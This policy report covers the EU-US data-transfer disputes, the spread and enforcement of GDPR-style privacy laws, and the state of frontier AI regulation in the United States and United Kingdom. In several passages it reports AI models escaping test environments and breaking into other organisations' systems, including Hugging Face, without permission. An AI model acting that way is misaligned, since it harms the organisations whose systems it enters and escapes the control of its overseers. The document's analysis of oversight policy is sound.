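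In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely American agencies collected data held by technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to those agencies. The regulator declined to investigate, so Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the Safe Harbour decision. The Commission approved a second deal, Privacy Shield, in 2016, but the Court annulled it in 2020 in another case involving Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), both judgments were based on surveillance and the lack of redress for Europeans.

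The third deal, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, relies on an executive order by President Joe Biden. The order limits intelligence agencies to necessary and proportionate data collection and creates a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Despite its name, the court is part of the Justice Department. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the deal, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. He has appealed to the Court of Justice.

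On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, argued the same day in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the deal had collapsed, because EU treaty law requires independent oversight and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times. In July, the EDPB asked the Commission to review the deal.

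US and EU officials disagree with noyb. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes an American official who sees no practical effect on enforcement and a Commission official who says the ruling concerns the commercial side of the deal and does not affect the safeguards on government access. The Commission official's argument is a weak answer to noyb, since the treaty requirement of independent oversight also applies to companies. But the appeal may not settle the matter, because EU judges assess a decision on the facts at the time the Commission adopted it. Schrems is preparing a separate case. For now the framework is in force, and more than 3,700 companies use it.

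Washington has twice renegotiated its data agreement with the EU to protect data flows, but Congress has never passed a law to resolve the dispute. In 2022 a general privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 and then died, partly because Californian legislators didn't want a federal law to override their state's stronger one. The EU's Court of Justice had objected mainly to American surveillance, and Congress was even less willing to change the law on that. Biden therefore made changes by executive order, which any successor can revoke.

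The EU would also suffer if data stopped flowing to American cloud providers, so the Commission has a strong interest in finding each new deal adequate. After each judgment, companies kept sending data under standard contracts, though with more legal risk. Market access had much more effect on South Korea, a smaller economy that wanted the reform anyway, than on the United States.

### How far did Europe's rules spread?

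Sweden passed the first national data-privacy law in 1973. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted one over the whole period, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, which also includes territories, counts 179 of 240 jurisdictions in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. No climate or AI agreement has produced as much convergence in the form of national laws.

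Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the usual explanation the Brussels Effect, meaning the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through the size of its market, without other governments' agreement. In Bradford's account it has two forms. Companies may follow the European rule everywhere because selling separate versions of a product costs too much, and governments may then copy the rule into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local rivals to do the same. Bradford expects the effect only where the EU has a large market, the capacity to regulate and a strict rule, and where companies can neither move their customers elsewhere nor cheaply split their production.

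When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Governments also copied it openly. According to a map of such laws by CEPA, a Washington think tank, Albania's parliament declared its 2024 law to be in line with the GDPR. CEPA attributes the copying partly to shared concerns about privacy and partly to the wish to keep data flowing to and from Europe.

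Other evidence counts against the theory. A few weeks before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which meant the regulation would not cover them. An online service can tell where a user lives, so it can offer different versions in different places fairly cheaply. The United States, the largest market outside Europe and the one with the most affected companies, still has no general data-protection law.

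The number of national privacy laws doesn't show how much the EU influenced them either. Countries had been passing such laws for 45 years before the GDPR applied, many after joining Convention 108 or drawing on the OECD principles. Adequacy decisions are too rare to explain most of the rest. Roughly 140 of the countries Greenleaf counts lie outside the GDPR's area, and fewer than 20 countries and territories have ever held an adequacy decision. Many governments may have copied the European text because it was the best-known model, not to meet an EU condition. Whether the EU's influence extends to AI law depends on different markets and products.

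In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing data privacy laws matter more than new countries adopting such laws. The Commission has proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, a change that the EDPB strongly opposes. If the proposal passes, some countries that copied the original text will have stricter rules than the EU.

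### One text, very unequal enforcement

Inside the EU the adoption gap is now close to zero, since the same regulation applies in every member state. The differences lie in enforcement. The EDPB's figures for 2025 cover the EU and three neighbouring countries:

| Country | Number of fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
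| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,350 | €7,800 |

Ireland and France imposed nearly nine-tenths of the fines by value. A single Irish decision, against TikTok for sending European users' data to China, accounts for €530 million. Without it, Ireland's total would have been €773,000, slightly less than Bulgaria's.

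Fines are only a rough measure of enforcement effort. In Denmark the courts set them, and in 2025 an appeal court raised one fine from about €13,300 to about €200,700, the level the regulator had proposed. Regulators can also issue reprimands and order companies to stop using data.

Ireland matters so much because of the EU's one-stop-shop rule. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office, and Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland. The Irish regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators. If they object and it doesn't accept their objections, the EDPB decides. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the EDPB intervened, it fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021.

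Critics have accused the Irish regulator of being slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2021 that the regulator had left 98 percent of its major cross-border cases unresolved. The European Parliament asked the Commission that year to take Ireland to court, but the Commission did not. The regulator answered that it had to build cases able to survive years of litigation by very rich companies. It has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, more than regulators in any other country, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026).

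Both sides have a point. The Irish regulator issued its largest fines after other EU regulators had pressed it. It also sued the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for ordering it to widen three investigations into Meta's services, and lost in January 2025. But its cases do take a long time to finish. The TikTok inquiry took more than three and a half years, and Meta is still contesting the EDPB decision that led to its €1.2 billion fine in 2023.

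Money is part of the problem. The Irish government raised the regulator's budget from about €2 million in 2014 to about €28 million in 2024, which is less than Meta's revenue for two hours. A country that hosts the companies could also lose jobs and tax revenue if it enforces the rules strictly, while most of the users are elsewhere. A similar arrangement for AI would give the most power to the governments that host the leading developers.

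Cooperation has increased. Regulators opened 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before, and completed 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the EDPB had no dispute to settle by binding decision for the second year running. The EDPB sees this as a sign of growing consensus, though it could also mean that regulators have tired of objecting. A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from 2027.

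The United Kingdom and the EU have nearly identical data-protection law but enforce it very differently. Since 2018, British fines have totalled £65 million and EU fines more than €7.1 billion, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. Much of the difference arises because Ireland hosts the American companies, but even without the Irish fines the EU total is about 40 times the British one. The EDPB nevertheless welcomed the continuing alignment of British and EU law, while encouraging the Commission to monitor how the British regulator uses its powers.

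Some other countries passed privacy laws years before anyone could enforce them. Ecuador passed its law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, but the IAPP lists both among the countries that only recently created an agency to enforce their laws. India passed its law in 2023 but did not issue the rules to bring it into force until 2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites critics who warn that poorer countries copying European rules often lack the capacity to enforce them. An adequacy review would expose a missing regulator, as it did in South Korea, but most countries with a privacy law have never gone through such a review.

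## Why did United States policy turn after the first summits?

The United States already had a policy on frontier models when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it.

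### What Biden ordered and Trump revoked

Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that much computation at the time. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence.

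During the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their main new models before release. By then, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) had reported that agencies had finished on time every task due within 270 days of Biden's executive order on AI. Apple had just joined 15 other companies in a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

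Of the four promises, Biden's government did the most to carry out the one on outside testing, though only with the companies' consent. Biden's order required companies to report test results but not accidents, and it did not protect whistleblowers in AI companies. American ministers endorsed the Seoul plan for common risk thresholds in May 2024, but the order's numerical thresholds were amounts of computing power, used only to determine who had to file reports. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

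The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February his government refused to sign the Paris summit statement. In July it published an AI Action Plan, which Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes as a roadmap for keeping the country's global lead.

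In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models under voluntary agreements, but it concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also studies foreign AI systems and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

The United States has since broken few of the promises it signed. It dropped the Seoul plan, but it signed neither of the 2026 texts that contain the promises on incident reporting and whistleblowers. It narrowed the gap between its international commitments and its domestic rules mainly by promising less, as it did when it left climate agreements.

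### What a statute would have changed

Trump could end the reporting duty with his signature alone, but repealing a statute would have required a majority in the House and, usually, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Republicans had 53 senators in January 2025, so at least seven Democrats would have had to agree.

Congress has passed one durable AI law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. It became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill and directs federal agencies' work on AI (House Science Committee hearing paper, 2026). The act has outlasted two changes of president, but it covers research and coordination and does not regulate developers. Biden left no comparable law on frontier models, because Republicans controlled the House from 2023 and neither chamber passed one.

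A statute would not have guaranteed enforcement. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the deadline several times. A president hostile to a testing law could similarly leave its regulator without staff, and the outcome gap would then be large even though the adoption gap was small.

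Legislators can reduce that risk by letting someone other than the president, such as a state attorney general, enforce the law. They can also write the law with the other party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

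### Companies that check themselves

Trump returned to frontier safety in 2026, again by executive action. On 2 June he signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In August the White House discussed the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold is classified. If so, the United States now has a government threshold of a kind, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

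Models under test then reached outside systems in a series of incidents. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page text. The White House calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

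Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It should also make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
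3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers involves a government agency. The text creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

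The accord is firmer on outside testing than the Paris Declaration that followed in November, because it has no exception for cases where testing is not "appropriate". But an auditor who checks a company's controls may never test the model itself. Mascellino's and Duball's accounts mention no common thresholds, incident reports to the government or whistleblower protections.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle punish a company that broke such a promise, as it could punish American companies that broke privacy promises to Europeans. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Since June the president has been able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

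Trump's later remarks fit this preference for voluntary measures. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two statements are compatible if by guardrails he meant measures that companies choose to adopt.

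### Four proposals and no federal law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but members of both parties have drafted several.

| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Published safety frameworks; liability of up to $1 million a day | Would override laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; its sponsors turned the frontier part into the FRONTIER Act |
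| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (the same sponsors) | Published frameworks, outside audits, incident reports to a new Commerce under secretary | Would override less than the June draft | In two House committees since 23 July |
| Senate duty-of-care draft, September 2026 (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Design against catastrophic risk; government power to block a release | Would override them | No published text by mid-September |
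| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency powers | Would let states go further | Outline only |

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page June draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to explain how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to cover risks from using a model internally, including the risk that it gets around human oversight.

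Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the narrower bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors had revised it over seven weeks of comments, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee.

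The Senate negotiators went further on government power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a plan under which the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Four days later there was still no text, and by the end of the month Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

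By September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had given one reason for the turn, saying that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the work of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive". The task force, led by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, had produced 89 recommendations on AI. In January the House Science Committee's paper had still cited them as a guide, noting that many matched Trump's Action Plan.

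The latest plan comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text. They have little time, since bills that this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027.

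### What the states enacted

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to have outside auditors check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. After the veto, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

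Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York followed on 19 December, when Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act only on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both laws use the 10²⁶ limit from Biden's revoked order, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds their scope identical apart from a few qualifiers, such as New York's exemption for academic research.

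| Promise | California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | New York, RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed risk thresholds | Partly: large developers publish their own thresholds, and the state sets none | Partly, in the same way |
| Outside testing | No duty: developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No duty to admit outside auditors |
| Incident reporting | Yes: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes: within 72 hours |
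| Whistleblower protection | Yes: for employees who work on serious safety risks, plus an anonymous internal channel | No specific protection in the act |

California has therefore written two of the four promises into law, and New York one. On thresholds, both states require what companies promised in Seoul rather than what ministers planned there. Illinois has since enacted a third law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

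Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California chose disclosure over limits on what models may do. This lets a developer satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties.

It is still hard to tell how well the law works. Developers send their incident reports to the state's emergency services office, which is due to publish its first summary in 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. Plaintiffs have already cited the law in a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

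On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for emergency powers and for safety standards that the state would set. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's recommendations nor the federal proposals settle what evidence would justify a shutdown. The Seoul ministers meant to answer that question. Without an agreed threshold, an official with emergency powers would have to answer it during the emergency, probably under pressure from the company's lawyers.

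### A floor or a ceiling

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. Under a floor, a developer would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, while under a ceiling it could take the full 15 days.

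In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, without adding federal safety rules. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. He could not cancel the laws himself because only Congress or a court can.

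Since then the offer to the states has improved. The June 2026 draft would pre-empt state laws for only three years, and only those on developing models, not on using them. The sponsors would "federalise" the three states' frontier laws, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. The group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state.

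Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers need one national rule, and models do cross state lines as soon as a company releases them. The argument is reasonable for most AI laws but weaker for frontier models, because the states have largely copied one another's rules for them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline will meet the others too. The stronger case for a federal law is that Congress could require more than the states have, such as audits or government testing. A federal law that only copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would do little for the public.

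### Party, China, money and voters

The change of party best explains the timing. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so within hours of taking office. In the terms used earlier, this was voluntary defection by a new government that had never wanted the commitment. Party explains much less about Congress, where almost every Republican senator voted against the moratorium and Republicans have co-sponsored each of the 2026 proposals. At the state level, a Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047.

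Rivalry with China is the main argument opponents of regulation use, and Trump raised it in his remark about guardrails. But the rivalry was just as real in 2023, when Biden signed his order and both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The argument also applies only to rules that slow developers down, and publishing a framework or reporting a break-in takes a leading company very little time. Since September, the two governments have also held bilateral talks on AI.

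The influence of company money is harder to judge. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, uniform rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Leading the Future began work seven months after Trump revoked the order, so it cannot have caused the revocation. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly for Trump, yet he had publicly supported SB 1047. The industry has also not obtained pre-emption, which many of its companies wanted most.

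The influence of lobbying is clearer in what the state laws leave out. *The New Republic*'s *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle, and the law omits SB 1047's audits and duty of care. The RAISE Act lost a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and its top fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. Putnam would expect this when a few companies bear the cost of a rule.

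Voters did not ask for the turn. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most adults thought AI was developing too fast. But opinion matters to legislators only if people vote on it, and AI was rarely a headline issue in the 2026 campaign, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

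The incidents of summer 2026 may have given the subject more weight. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups, from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. Within two weeks Trump gathered the companies at the White House, but he offered the groups nothing binding.

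### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. This changes only one of the four causes, the party in power, and only in the legislature. John Thune will no longer decide what the Senate votes on, and Ted Cruz will no longer chair the committee that oversees the Commerce Department's model testers. Democratic chairs can hold hearings on the incidents and demand documents from the companies, which might make voters care more. They can also prevent a floor vote on a bare moratorium on state laws.

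Passing a law is much harder. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and usually 290 representatives. Democrats would need many Republican votes even if they agreed among themselves, and they do not fully agree. Trahan and Klobuchar have both worked on texts that override state laws, while Jacobs wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

The most likely way for Congress to pass a frontier AI bill is to attach it to one that the president would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The 2020 AI law passed this way, although Congress had to override Trump's veto of the defence bill. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are now possible. However, Congress cannot make a president sign a summit declaration, and a president who wants to sign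 one will probably not take office before January 2029. Without a statute, that president's successor could again abandon the commitments.

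## Why does the United Kingdom still have no frontier AI law?

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law mainly for reasons inside the government, whereas veto players explain much of the American record. A British prime minister with a majority can pass laws that an American president cannot. Labour promised a law on frontier models in the July 2024 election and won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The unelected House of Lords can usually only delay a government's bills.

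### Three years of delay

In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Commons technology committee urged Rishi Sunak's Conservative government to announce a "tightly focused" AI bill that November. The committee warned that, with an election coming, Parliament might otherwise not pass one until the end of 2025, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Sunak hosted the summit and founded the AI Safety Institute, the world's first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI, but he introduced no bill.

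Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test new models before their release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that six months later some had still not given the institute access. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* announced its last report before the election, which asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

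Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they now wanted a broader bill, also covering copyright, which would take at least another year. Plans to require testing before release lapsed in the last months of Starmer's government.

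Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, just after several OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Parliament soon pressed the new government to act. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee called for an AI law and an oversight body "with teeth".

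Burnham chose to seek an international agreement first. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members, large economies including the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Ministers created the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, without an act of Parliament. Its main job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. It has no power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

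Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. The institute can ask for early access, and the developer can agree, offer a shorter test or refuse. If the testers find that the model would help an amateur make a pathogen, they can warn the developer and tell ministers. The developer then decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as planned. It could legally refuse the test or release the model against the institute's advice.

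The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the same weakness. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

The institute still has some influence, because its scientists are well regarded and a company that ignored a serious warning from them would look bad if the warning became public. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, after work with leading developers and the American government. Its access to American models may therefore depend partly on good relations with Washington.

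Britain also has a reasonable argument for not turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator. Engineers may talk more freely to scientists who cannot fine their employer. Britain keeps its air accident investigators separate from its aviation regulator partly for the same reason. But airlines have to deal with both bodies, and Britain has no equivalent regulator for frontier models.

### The four promises in British law

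The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework. Six of them fall under the four promises that recur in the international texts.

| Promise | Firmest wording the UK has endorsed | Position in British law | Gaps on the committee's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed risk thresholds | Seoul, 2024: governments to work out common thresholds by the next summit | None | No definition of acceptable harms or thresholds |
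| Outside testing | Paris Declaration, 2026: comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise | No duty; the institute tests by consent | No power to demand access; no independent verification of safety claims; no evidence required before release |
| Incident reporting | Paris Declaration: "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | No duty on developers | No mandatory reporting |
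| Whistleblower protection | Paris Declaration: governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | General employment law only | Insufficient protection |

Britain has clearly broken its promise on thresholds. Its promises on testing and reporting were so weak that it can keep them without a law. For example, the Paris sentence on testing requires nothing of Britain, because Britain has set no testing standard for frontier models. Its promise on whistleblowers is firm, but it dates from 9 November 2026, so it is too early to call it broken.

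Labour's promise to its own voters was much stronger than anything British ministers have signed abroad. The "binding regulation" it proposed for the leading developers would have covered most of the committee's list. Britain has fallen a little short of the summit texts but very far short of Labour's manifesto.

British law gives whistleblowers some protection. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, an employer may not dismiss a worker for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent such a disclosure. An engineer in London who reported that a model was about to endanger people's health could probably rely on the act. An engineer who reported that a company's safety tests were careless would have a harder case, because no British law requires the tests. Most people who build frontier models work outside the United Kingdom, so the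 act is unlikely to cover them.

Parliament is considering a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not, even if it had seen the same model break out of a test environment a month earlier.

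States have promised less or nothing on the committee's other four gaps. These are the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model, weak controls on how developers use models internally, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate liability and redress. A release is irreversible when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the model and nobody can recall it.

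### The government's reasons

Ministers point out that other countries build the models. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. He added that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

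The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law may push developers to train their models elsewhere, but it does not protect British people from those models once companies sell them in Britain.

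The argument about where companies build models is better. The committee accepts that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. A British law could not stop a training run in California, and a model that escaped from a laboratory there could attack British hospitals regardless of any law Parliament had passed. The exception is Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London.

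A government can regulate what foreign companies sell in its territory. British data-protection law already covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the United Kingdom. A frontier AI law could likewise require anyone selling a frontier model there to submit it for testing and report serious incidents. Enforcement would be harder against a company with no British office or assets, and close to impossible for a model whose weights are already public.

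Strict rules might also lead companies to release their models later in Britain, or not at all. The clearest statement of this concern comes from outside the government, in Elle Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Smith argues that the country depends on American and Chinese models and needs the newest ones quickly to find and fix security flaws. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union.

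Those figures don't show that a frontier AI law would do much harm. Companies held back 7% of releases in Britain when it had no such law, so something else must have caused those delays. The EU figure is only 4 percentage points higher, and the EU has several other laws that might explain some of the difference. Still, the percentages don't show how long the delays lasted or whether they affected the most useful models, and a few months without a tool that finds security flaws could matter a great deal.

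A broader worry about growth lies behind the lack of a law. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that "the UK fears impeding growth" and that it points to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer disagreed with the fear, and noted that ministers were willing to pass a law on cyber security.

Burnham has relied most on the argument that no country can act alone. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on nations to "urgently come together". He asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but did not announce a requirement that they accept it.

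### The committee's case against waiting

Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to Burnham's party. Its inquiry into AI security risks began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

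The committee draws the opposite conclusion about foreign developers, that Britain needs its own safeguards because it does not control those developers. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, and British firms will adopt those models because they are cheap and easy to use. Systems from abroad could then spread widely through the economy before the country can manage their risks.

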